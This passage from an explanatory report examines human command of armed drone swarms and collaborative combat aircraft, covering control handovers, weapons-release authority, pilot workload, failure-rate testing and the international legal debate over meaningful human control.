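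The evidence on specialized roles is also mixed. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), pairs performed best with equal roles. In pairs assigned fixed roles, the less busy person was easily distracted. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* found that specialization correlated with performance, but good teams may be quicker to specialize. A person whose only job is to approve attacks could have long periods with nothing to do, as Patriot crews did.

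Commanders can also keep separate groups and lend each other robots. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023), 26 pairs of people led 20 simulated robots to tasks that each needed between one and 12 robots. Lending let the partners work farther apart and reduced the distance the robots traveled. It didn't significantly change the scores, partly because some people spent time waiting for borrowed robots to arrive. Talking helped more, with pairs who could speak averaging 103 points and those who could only send requests through the software averaging 96.

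For a search, either arrangement seems workable if people can talk to each other. Attack approvals need a stricter rule, because Miyauchi and colleagues warn of "diffusion of responsibility" when everyone shares every robot. Reviewers could still draw from one queue, but the software should assign each proposal to a named person before showing it.

### A handover, step by step

Lending was simple in that experiment because the robots were interchangeable and unarmed. Armed drones may be halfway through an attack when they change hands. Suppose a commander with a weakening radio link wants to hand 40 of them to a colleague. A careful handover would have five steps:

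1. The outgoing commander selects the drones and sends an offer with a deadline. The outgoing commander stays in charge, so nothing is lost if the colleague is too busy.
2. The software briefs the incoming commander on the state of the swarm. The outgoing commander adds anything the software can't know, such as a suspicion that people are sheltering in a building.
3. The incoming commander reads back the limits and any attacks in progress, then accepts. Silence counts as a refusal.
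4. The software transfers authority by sending the drones a new handover number. A drone that receives it takes orders only from the incoming commander.
5. Each drone confirms its new commander to both people. If only 38 drones reply, the outgoing commander remains responsible for the other two.

Both commanders should be able to stop any drone at any time. Otherwise, someone who sees a drone making a mistake might lose time finding out who is in charge of it.

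If the link might drop the last message, no exchange of messages can make both commanders certain that the handover has worked. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals problem. The handover number at least prevents a single drone from obeying two people, but each commander might still think the other has taken charge. Search drones can carry on for a while without a commander, but armed drones should hold fire until a commander has confirmed taking charge.

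The briefing has to cover more than the drones' positions:

- the active plays, their settings and the reason for each one
- signals the commander hasn't sent yet, and what each would start
- no-strike zones, time limits and other restrictions, with the name of whoever set them
- whether the swarm attacks by consent or by exception
- proposals that are waiting for an answer, and the time left for each
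- drones that are out of contact, with their last known positions and orders

Missing the fourth item can be fatal, as it may have been when a Patriot battery shot down the American F/A-18.

Pending proposals are the most urgent part of a handover. If the veto window is 30 seconds and the briefing takes 45, the window for any proposal already open will close before the briefing ends. Under management by exception, the attack could then go ahead while both commanders were busy with the handover. The software should pause pending attacks and present them to the incoming commander as new proposals. If the outgoing commander has already approved an attack, the incoming commander should confirm it when there is time, since the situation may have changed.

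### NATO's levels of control

NATO has a technical standard, STANAG 4586, for letting one unit's control station work with another's drones. Member countries ratified it in 2002, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. The standard has five levels.

| Level | What the control station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone |
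| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Also control the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Also launch and recover the drone |

The levels let a unit share control of only some of a drone's functions. An infantry squad might get level 3 so it can point the camera while the drone's own unit continues to fly it. NATO assumes that at levels 3 to 5, someone outside the unit responsible for the drone may operate it or its payload.

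Compatible equipment is only part of a handover, and NATO's 2017 edition doesn't cover operators' proficiency or define how units should work together. The five levels also fit a single drone better than a swarm, because none of them separates the authority to call a play from the authority to change a limit or approve an attack, which matters a great deal if the payload is a weapon.

### From ground troops to a helicopter

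The US Marine Corps tested a simple handover in southern California in May 2026. Marines on the ground launched a Neros Archer, a small attack drone that a person flies by watching its video feed. They then passed control to operators aboard a UH-1Y Venom helicopter orbiting miles away, as Sampson (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*. In NATO's terms, the helicopter crew had roughly level 4 control, since other people had handled the launch.

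The Marine Corps wanted to know whether helicopters could extend the reach of such drones. A helicopter can often keep a clear radio path to a drone that a hill would hide from troops on the ground. Captain Quinton Thornbury, one of the pilots, described a different primary objective: to release a drone from the moving helicopter and steer it from the back of the aircraft.

The handover involved one drone rather than a swarm, so the new operators had only one video feed to take over and no division of tasks to understand. Even a fighter pilot handing a single uncrewed jet to another pilot might have to explain what the jet was doing.

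### Tracing an order to a person

When several people command a swarm, it can be hard to tell afterward who ordered an attack. Recording names in the log would have solved CCAST's problem, but for many orders Northrop Grumman's crew would have had to record both who chose the action and who entered it.

For every attack, the record should hold:

- who decided on it, who entered the order and who approved it
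- who commanded each drone at the time, with the handover number
- the play, its settings, the limits and the software version in force
- what each person's screen displayed, and how old that information was
- when each drone received its orders, and what it did next

Suppose the outgoing commander orders an attack at 2:01:50 p.m. The incoming commander takes over at 2:02:20 and cancels the attack at 2:02:30, but one drone misses the handover and cancellation messages and drops its bomb at 2:02:40. With a full record, an investigator can see who ordered the attack, who tried to stop it, and who let the drones continue an attack without a radio link.

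The control stations and drones also need synchronized clocks so that the recorded times are reliable. If the incoming commander's clock was 20 seconds slow, the cancellation really came at 2:02:50, after the bomb had fallen. Drones that explode on their targets destroy any records they carry, so they have to transmit the records before impact, and a jammer can block that transmission.

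## Fighter pilots directing collaborative combat aircraft

A collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and takes tasks from their pilots. Much like a swarm commander at a ground station, the pilot gives orders and leaves the steering to software, but directs a handful of capable jets instead of a hundred cheap drones. The pilot also has to fly a fighter and avoid getting shot down.

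Pilots have little time to direct drones during air combat. If two fighters 60 kilometers apart fly toward each other at 300 meters per second each, they will meet in 100 seconds. If a pilot spends five of those seconds reading a tablet, the fighters get 3 kilometers closer in that time. Screen space is also limited, because the fighter's own displays already show radar contacts, fuel and threats. In a 5-g turn, the pilot's hand feels five times as heavy, which makes small buttons hard to hit.

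CCAs can also be controlled from ground stations, where the operator isn't flying another aircraft. In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew one at Edwards Air Force Base in California using ground equipment built around a rugged laptop, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). The unit's commander said that "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled the aircraft on every flight. The exercise was meant to inform tactics and procedures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The flights are good evidence that ordinary airmen can run a CCA when they have nothing else to fly.

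Selecting drones is easier when there are only a few. The CCAST commanders found it tedious to pick vehicles by hand from a large pool, while a pilot with two uncrewed jets can do it with one tap. But losing one jet halves the pilot's force, so the pilot has more reason to follow what each one is doing.

### The Air Force program in late 2026

The Air Force announced production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, on June 17, 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The production versions drop the Y, which marks a prototype. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, said the price was classified but met or beat the goal of roughly $30 million, a third of the cost of an F-35. By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production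 line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its design, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*.

The U.S. Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In September it raised its nearer-term plans to at least 500 by 2032, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

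The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately. This software works out how to carry out a pilot's order, for example which route to fly to a patrol area. Six companies can compete to supply it: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI each received funding for six months of further work. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

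All the software has to fit a common government-owned architecture so that it can move from one aircraft to another. By late February 2026, the YFQ-42A had flown with Collins' software and the YFQ-44A with two different systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*.

Interchangeable software could surprise a pilot because two programs might carry out the same patrol order with different turns, or return to base at different fuel levels. Pilots would have to learn how each program behaves as well as how the aircraft does, and learn the software again after a large update. The contract also ties the full license fee partly to feedback from operators. This gives suppliers a reason to build software that pilots like, but a busy pilot may prefer software that prompts them less often, even if it leaves out some necessary prompts.

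The one serious setback in testing came in April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Test flights of the design stopped for about six weeks. They resumed in May with a software fix, which suggests that software contributed to the crash. Helfrich said the accident played no part in the decision to buy both designs.

### One tasking, from the tablet to the drone

The clearest public list of commands comes from a February 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for CCA. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* reports that the pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface to order tactical maneuvers, change waypoints, and send the drone to fly a combat air patrol (circling in an area to guard it) and engage an airborne threat.

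A tasking built from these commands might go like this:

1. The pilot selects a drone, chooses "combat air patrol" and touches a point on the map 40 kilometers ahead. This is in effect a play, with altitude and use of radar among its settings.
2. A data link carries the order to the drone, where the autonomy software plans a route around the point and checks the fuel.
3. The drone reports that it can arrive in three minutes and stay for 50.
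4. The pilot accepts the plan, moves the point or cancels.
5. The drone's radar, or another aircraft's, detects an unknown jet, which appears on the pilot's display.
6. The pilot identifies the jet as hostile and orders the drone to engage it. The software steers the drone into a firing position and reports that it is ready.
7. The pilot approves the launch or cancels.

The right default when the pilot doesn't answer depends on the step. If the pilot is too busy to answer at step 4, the drone can safely start the patrol, since the pilot can call it back. At step 7, the drone should not fire if the pilot doesn't answer.

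"Cancel" also needs a precise meaning. At step 7 it could mean that the drone keeps its missile but continues toward the enemy, or that it turns around. A pilot under attack may not have time to check which one the software will carry out. A switch on the throttle that always sends the drones back to a safe position would be more dependable than a button on a tablet.

### Who authorizes weapons release

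The U.S. Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator," who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. It made both commitments in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert.

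Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Anduril's account of the July test. The company's software received a track, which is data on a target's position and movement. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired as instructed. That order is the only human decision the account mentions between takeoff and missile launch, so the test may not have included step 7 in the example above, a separate approval just before firing.

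General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's major weapons programs, said the tests showed that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." This fits the promise of human control if the pilot authorizes an attack on one particular target in the next minute. It fits less well if the pilot can also authorize attacks on any enemy fighter in a given block of sky for the next half hour, because that might include aircraft nobody has detected yet.

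The difference may also affect how the Pentagon reviews the aircraft. The Air Force calls CCAs semi-autonomous, a category that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. A CCA that could choose its targets from the aircraft in a block of sky would probably count as autonomous.

An early order to fire can go out of date even with a single chosen target. If the drone needs 40 seconds to reach a firing position and the closing speed is 600 meters per second, the drone and its target will be 24 kilometers closer by then, and a friendly jet may have entered the area. A second approval would let the pilot check again, but it would take a few more seconds and require a working link at the moment of launch. The promise of control "at all times", taken literally, means that a CCA must hold its fire whenever jamming cuts it off.

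The July test didn't require a pilot to deal with these problems, because the missile flew at a "digital target" that existed only in software and nobody had to identify a real aircraft. General Atomics' design followed later in the year, launching an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, as *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on December 2.

### What the F-22 flights tested

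The Air Force plans to pair its first CCAs with the F-22, a single-seat fighter. The first known flight in which an F-22 pilot controlled an uncrewed jet took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range in October 2025. The companies involved paid for the flight themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*, which dates it to October 17. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) gives the date as October 21.

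The equipment was fairly simple. The F-22 and the MQ-20 each carried a new radio, and the pilot's tablet sent orders through a module that connected it to the fighter's systems. According to Lockheed Martin (2025), the pilot commanded the drone to carry out a specific mission profile. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the flight as a mock mission. The flight showed that an order could reach the drone from the cockpit and produce the right behavior. The February 2026 flight used a wider range of commands.

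An F-22 pilot first controlled one of the new CCAs in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot, whom the Air Force called an airborne "quarterback", gave high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A, and the drone's software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Both CCA designs had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but D'Urso reports that the fighters didn't control the drones on those flights. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, likewise described actual teaming trials as still to come in September.

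In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and had them carry out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). This was closer to a swarm than the October flight, which had only one drone.

| Date | Who gave the orders | Uncrewed aircraft | What happened | What remained untested |
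|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Mock mission | Control of an actual CCA |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Maneuvers, new waypoints, patrol, engagement of a threat | Control of an actual CCA |
| July 2026 | An operator, not in an F-22 | One YFQ-44A | Live missile at a digital target | Identifying a real aircraft |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Maneuvers and simulated combat tasks | Control of several CCAs at once |
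| November 2026 | Unclear | Several CCAs | Formation flight and air combat tactics | Live combat |

The separate parts therefore work, but the F-22 flights didn't combine them. In publicly reported tests, no F-22 pilot has yet directed two CCAs, let alone done so while another aircraft attacks. Exercises with many crewed aircraft are a better place to try this. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that CCAs would join one called Emerald Flag.

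### How many aircraft per pilot

The basic planning figure is two CCAs per fighter. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the figure of 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 200 next-generation fighters and 300 F-35s. At the same ratio, the 500 CCAs planned for 2032 would supply 250 fighters. Kendall's ratio was a budgeting assumption and wasn't based on measurements of how many CCAs a pilot can handle.

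One pilot can probably direct only a few CCAs at once. Suppose flying and fighting leave a pilot 15 free seconds in every minute, and each CCA needs 6 seconds of attention. The pilot could then direct two CCAs, which would take 12 seconds, but not three, which would take 18. If better software cut the time for each CCA to 3 seconds, the pilot could direct five. However, a pilot who is dodging a missile may have no free seconds for a minute or more, and even a single CCA would then have to manage without new orders.

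Most simulations used to measure operators' limits leave out this competing work. The participants in the experiments on consent and exception had no fighter to fly, and the drone pilots in *FleetScape* sat safely on the ground. Their results are better read as upper limits for a fighter pilot than as estimates. The F-22 flights don't provide an estimate either, because a test with one drone can't measure how much work a second one adds.

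A more useful experiment would have the same pilots fly the same simulated air battle with no CCAs, then with one, two and four. Researchers should count how often pilots lose their own aircraft and how often they approve a wrong target, as well as asking how busy they felt, because a pilot can feel comfortable with four CCAs and still miss a missile that hits the fighter.

On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, of the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that he wanted CCA controls to be as simple as a phone, whose screen lets people use complex electronics without thinking. He said that decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be "largely intuitive" for the person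 in the fight.

Intuitive controls suit movement orders better than weapons orders. A clean red symbol on a map looks equally convincing whether three radars support identifying an aircraft as hostile or the identification rests on one doubtful radar reading. Cropsey is right that a pilot can't read through raw sensor data in the middle of a battle, but the display for a weapons decision should keep at least one sign of doubt, such as how many sensors support the identification or how old the data are.

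### One seat, two seats or an airborne controller

Lockheed Martin presents the October 2025 flight as evidence that one person is enough. OJ Sanchez, head of its Skunk Works division, said it showed single-seat aircraft commanding drones "with simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit." The argument has practical force because the F-22 and F-35 have no second seat, and an air force that required one would have to leave most of its stealth fighters out of the program. The pilot also has the most immediate knowledge of the fight and doesn't lose time explaining it to someone else.

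Supporters of a second crew member answer that directing drones is a full job. In a two-seat jet, the person in the back could watch the CCAs while the pilot flies, and each could catch the other's mistakes. Boeing has promoted the rear seat of its F-15EX for this purpose. Boeing has a commercial interest in the debate, as does Lockheed, which makes the single-seat F-22 and F-35.

The strongest practical example of a third arrangement comes from Australia. On December 8, 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 that destroyed a jet-powered target drone, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The Ghost Bat's controller was aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew of operators. A two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet supplied targeting data, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at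 Target Drone* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) reports that the E-7A had custody of the Ghost Bat, which received authority to engage before it fired, but that the full control scheme remains unpublished.

An operator aboard an E-7A has a proper workstation and colleagues to consult, and doesn't have to dodge missiles while judging a target. But the E-7A is a modified airliner that has to stay well behind the fighting, and a longer radio link is easier to jam. If the enemy shot down the E-7A, several fighters could also lose the use of their drones.

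The two approaches can work together if the division of authority is clear. The E-7A's crew could approve weapons and monitor the drones' condition while the fighter pilot tells the drones where to fly. If the link to the E-7A failed, the pilot could take over using a procedure agreed before takeoff, and the drones would hold fire until the pilot confirmed. For the Air Force's first CCAs, this arrangement seems safer than relying on the pilot alone, at least until tests show how well a single pilot copes with two drones under attack.

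### The Navy, Europe and China

The US Navy is at an earlier stage than the Air Force. In 2025 it hired four companies to develop concepts for CCAs that can operate from aircraft carriers, and Lockheed Martin is working on the control system. The Navy already has many two-seat jets, and in tests that Boeing announced in 2020, the crew of one of them, an EA-18G Growler, directed two other Growlers that stood in for drones.

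European countries have several separate projects. Airbus announced in 2025 that it would put its own mission software on American-made Valkyrie drones for the German Air Force, which is due to have them ready for combat by 2029. Turkey's Kizilelma drone launched two air-to-air missiles in December 2025, one of them at a physical target drone, seven months before an American CCA first launched a missile.

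China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S, and foreign analysts widely expect the second crew member to direct drones. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic-warfare jet. Like the American photographs from the following summer, the video shows the aircraft flying together but doesn't prove that anyone in the crewed jets was directing the drone.

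## What a commander can foresee when engagements emerge from the swarm

A pilot with two uncrewed jets can choose a target for each. When dozens of drones find targets and divide them among themselves, nobody chooses each drone's target in advance, so the commander has to rely on predictions. Engineers can set limits on what the swarm can do, and testers can estimate the odds of each outcome, but which drone will strike what and when can depend on details as small as a gust of wind.

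### Half a second late

Suppose a commander approves attacks on missile launchers in a valley for two minutes and sends three drones with one bomb each. The valley contains two launchers and a moving logging truck that the drones' software mistakes for a launcher. The truck leaves the approved area after 93 seconds. Each drone bombs the first vehicle on its route unless another drone has already claimed it, and otherwise flies on to a second one.

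| Drone | First vehicle | Second vehicle, if the first is taken |
|---|---|---|
| A | Launcher 1, at 60.0 seconds | Logging truck, at 90 seconds |
| B | Launcher 1, at 60.3 seconds | Launcher 2, at 70 seconds |
| C | Launcher 2, at 80 seconds | Logging truck, at 95 seconds |

In calm air, A bombs launcher 1 and B bombs launcher 2. C flies on toward the truck, but the truck leaves the valley two seconds before C can reach it.

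Now suppose a gust delays A by half a second. B gets to launcher 1 first and bombs it. A finds it already bombed, flies on and bombs the truck at 90.5 seconds, probably killing the driver. C bombs launcher 2. The gust has changed what all three drones do.

The commander could have known before launch that, with or without the gust, the swarm could drop at most three bombs, and only in the valley during those two minutes, as long as the drones' positions and clocks were right. Testers could also have estimated the odds of the swarm bombing the truck. If wind delays A by 0.3 to 3 seconds on one flight in five, and nothing else varies, the swarm bombs the truck in 20 percent of missions. But to know whether today's mission is one of them, the commander would have to predict A's arrival to within a fraction of a second.

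Limits alone can allow a great deal of harm. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes the drone maker behind Ukraine's one-off test of fully autonomous attacks: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He knew the area, but not who or what the drones would find in it. InternetUA reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and that it is unclear how well the autonomous drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

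A drone can also cause harm outside its limits by accident. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that its operators had programmed to destroy propane tanks at a gas station in July 2026. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. With more drones, a swarm has more chances of such a crash, and a rule about what the software may attack doesn't control where a damaged drone comes down.

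### Why prediction is hard

Timing mattered in the valley because each drone's claim changed the choices left to the others. Lost messages can also change what the drones choose. When one of 40 drones announces a claim, each of the other 39 either receives it or doesn't, so a single announcement has 2³⁹ possible outcomes, or about 550 billion. Most of them probably make little difference, but engineers can't simulate them all to find the ones that matter.

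The effects can also be counterintuitive. If A misses B's claim in the gusty version of the mission, both drones bomb launcher 1 and the truck escapes. Better radios would make this less common, so the drones would waste fewer bombs but kill more truck drivers.

One drone's misidentification can spread to the others too. Suppose the software allows an attack only when it calculates at least a 90 percent probability that a vehicle is a launcher, and it starts by treating launchers and trucks as equally likely. From A's camera, it calculates a 70 percent probability for the logging truck, or odds of 7 to 3. The other two drones have the same software and a similar view, and get the same result. If the software treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies their odds together and gets 343 to 27, a probability of about 93 percent. The drones can then attack, although three similar pictures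 contain little more evidence than one.

A single camera can produce the same result if the other drones relay A's report and A's software counts each copy as new. Labeling every report with its original camera and time prevents this double counting. The labels don't help when several cameras run the same software and therefore make the same mistake.

An enemy makes the odds less reliable by deliberately looking for rare failures. If one arrangement of decoys in a thousand fools the swarm, it will fail in about 0.1 percent of random tests, but an enemy who discovers that arrangement can use it every time.

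Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers didn't foresee. This problem is separate from emergent behavior in a swarm. The three drones in the valley follow fixed rules that fit in one sentence, yet nobody could have predicted the outcome from those rules alone. Banning learning during a mission would remove one source of surprise, but it would not have saved the truck.

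### How well people predict a swarm

The *FleetScape* experiment suggests that people can anticipate a group's progress better than trouble with individual drones. As the fleet grew, the pilots still had a fair idea of how the group's work would progress but lost track of which drones were likely to stop.

However, their scores combine noticing with predicting, and the drones were inspecting buildings, not competing for targets. Individual drones would probably be harder to predict in a swarm where one drone's choice changes the next one's.

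Training could help. In the experiments on when to send a swarm a new order, participants learned with practice to send it close to the best moment. But those swarms repeated the same simple behavior, which gave people a pattern to learn. A commander who has practiced in calm air with good radio links may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold in battle.

### Testing a swarm

The most direct way to estimate the odds is to simulate a mission many times with different winds, lost messages and vehicle positions, and count the failures. Statistical model checking is a more rigorous version of this:

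1. Engineers write a rule that a computer can check, such as "no drone bombs a vehicle that isn't a launcher."
2. They run the simulation repeatedly with random conditions.
3. A program checks every run against the rule.
4. The engineers calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be, given the results.

Ordinary model checking instead examines every state the simulated system can reach, so it can prove that the model never breaks the rule. Most swarms have too many states for this to be practical. Ten drones that can each occupy any of 100 squares on a map have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, before counting differences in speed, battery level and messages.

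Suppose 300 random runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. To claim a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

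Even a 1 percent failure rate could be too high for an armed swarm. At that rate, an army that flies 200 missions has an 87 percent chance of at least one failure.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 runs took place in simulated summer weather, the engineers can't learn from them how the swarm performs in snow. If the swarm fails every time it snows, and it snows on a tenth of real missions, the true failure rate is at least 10 percent. Another 3,000 summer runs would make the engineers more confident in their estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

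Testers should count as a failure every wrong target that a drone claims or approaches, as well as every one it hits. In calm air, the drones in the valley mission destroy both launchers and nothing else, but the software has misidentified the truck, and C was on its way to bomb it. A test that records only the vehicles the drones hit would miss this.

After a software update, the engineers can't assume that earlier clean runs still count. The same applies if they fix a failure and rerun only the mission that failed.

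Field tests include wind, mud and radio faults that a simulation may leave out. At Fort Campbell, for example, physical drones blocked one another at launch, which virtual ones never did. But few militaries can afford hundreds of flights with a full swarm. Twenty flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. A flight with 40 drones counts as one test of how the group behaves, not 40, because all the drones share the same weather, enemy and network.

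Field flights are therefore more useful for checking the simulation than for measuring rare failures directly. If the simulation predicts that drones will lose 5 percent of their messages but they lose 30 percent in the field, engineers know that its other predictions need improving too.

### The logging truck as a test case

Countries have debated weapons of this kind since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2019 they agreed that human responsibility for decisions to use force "must be retained," according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). They disagree about when a person has to make those decisions.

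To compare their positions, suppose tests had shown that the software in the valley mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for launchers, and the commander knew that about 25 civilian trucks were there. If the errors are independent, there was a 40 percent chance that the software would mistake at least one of those trucks for a launcher (1 − 0.98²⁵). The commander could therefore have foreseen a mistake of this kind, though not the attack on this particular truck, and could have made such a mistake less likely by leaving the road out of the approved area.

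### Judgment before launch

The United States holds that people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, authorize it and order its use, without approving each attack. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the Geneva talks, says that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use autonomous functions. It warns that talking about such weapons as if they were human could wrongly suggest that people are less responsible.

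On this view, the important decision in the valley came before launch, when the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target. One strength of this view is that the commander had time to think then. Excluding the road would have protected all 25 trucks, while a hurried reviewer might have caught one mistake and missed the next.

However, the US approach depends on information reaching the right person. The developers might report the 2 percent error rate, senior officials might accept it for general use, and the commander might trust their approval. Unless someone combines the error rate with the traffic on that road, nobody has judged the risk of this attack. Article 36 (2025), a British advocacy group, found a similar gap in an early UN draft, which did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use.

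### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons when people can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the laws of war require. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people.

For swarms, the sensible reading of "anticipate" is that a commander needs to know the limits of the swarm's possible effects and how likely those effects are, including the odds of hitting civilians. A rule that required predicting exact events would prohibit almost every armed swarm that divides targets among its drones. A rule that required knowing only the limits would allow a commander to order the destruction of everything in an area, because that effect is easy to anticipate. With a 40 percent chance of misidentifying a civilian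 truck, the valley mission would be hard to defend under the sensible reading.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out attacks on objects whose use changes, such as a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. It wouldn't prevent attacks on objects that the software misidentifies. The logging truck, for example, wouldn't have been protected, because missile launchers would still be permitted targets.

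### Control over each attack

Campaigners want a person to keep control during the operation as well. Human Rights Watch and its partners in the Stop Killer Robots campaign call for a treaty that prohibits systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The treaty would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) explains what campaigners object to. A sensor collects data, software analyzes it, and the weapon applies force if the data meet certain conditions. This happens within an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part. In the valley, the commander approved a description of a launcher and an envelope of two minutes, and the logging truck matched the description closely enough to meet the weapon's conditions.

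Some governments have made similar arguments. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting, records Bangladesh's view that human control should cover specific targets, not just a category of them. Ireland told the same meeting that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

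If a person had been required to confirm each target, someone would have looked at a picture of the logging truck. A flew toward the truck for 30 seconds after finding launcher 1 taken, which might have been enough time for this check, depending on when the truck came into view of A's camera. Confirmation would not have guaranteed the driver's safety, since a person can also mistake a stack of logs for a missile in a blurry image, but it would have added a check by someone who wasn't relying on the same software.

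The drawback is that a jammed swarm can't attack, which militaries see as a serious weakness. But nobody can check the target while the swarm is jammed, and campaigners see that as a reason not to attack.

### Analyses of swarms in particular

Most positions in the debate concern autonomous weapons in general. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, lists swarms among several developments that make human control harder to maintain. It contrasts them with older defensive systems, which engage simple targets such as incoming shells and have an operator on site who understands the surroundings.

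Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) argues that the decentralized coordination that makes a swarm useful also makes it harder for a person to control. A swarm's strength comes from adapting without instructions, which it can't do if it has to wait for instructions about every change.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Swarm Robotics* (2020) examines how people command whole groups. In the valley, that means looking at the rule for claiming targets, which may seem a minor technical detail but determined who died. The commander approved an area and a type of target but may never have learned that a drone that loses its first target automatically flies on to another. If the rule had required A to ask for a new order instead, the truck would have survived the gust.

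More recently, UNIDIR has used realistic scenarios to have states apply the law to particular situations. It held four such workshops during the August and September session of the Geneva talks, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The method is promising for swarms because two countries can agree on the phrase "human control" and still disagree about whether the commander in the valley had it.

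### Who answers for the attack

It is hard to say which person should answer for the truck, but nobody in the debate proposes holding the drones responsible. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes a line in the UN draft that says responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and the American statement makes much the same point.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision, while a swarm's attacks result from many interactions. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon that is out of contact kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen.

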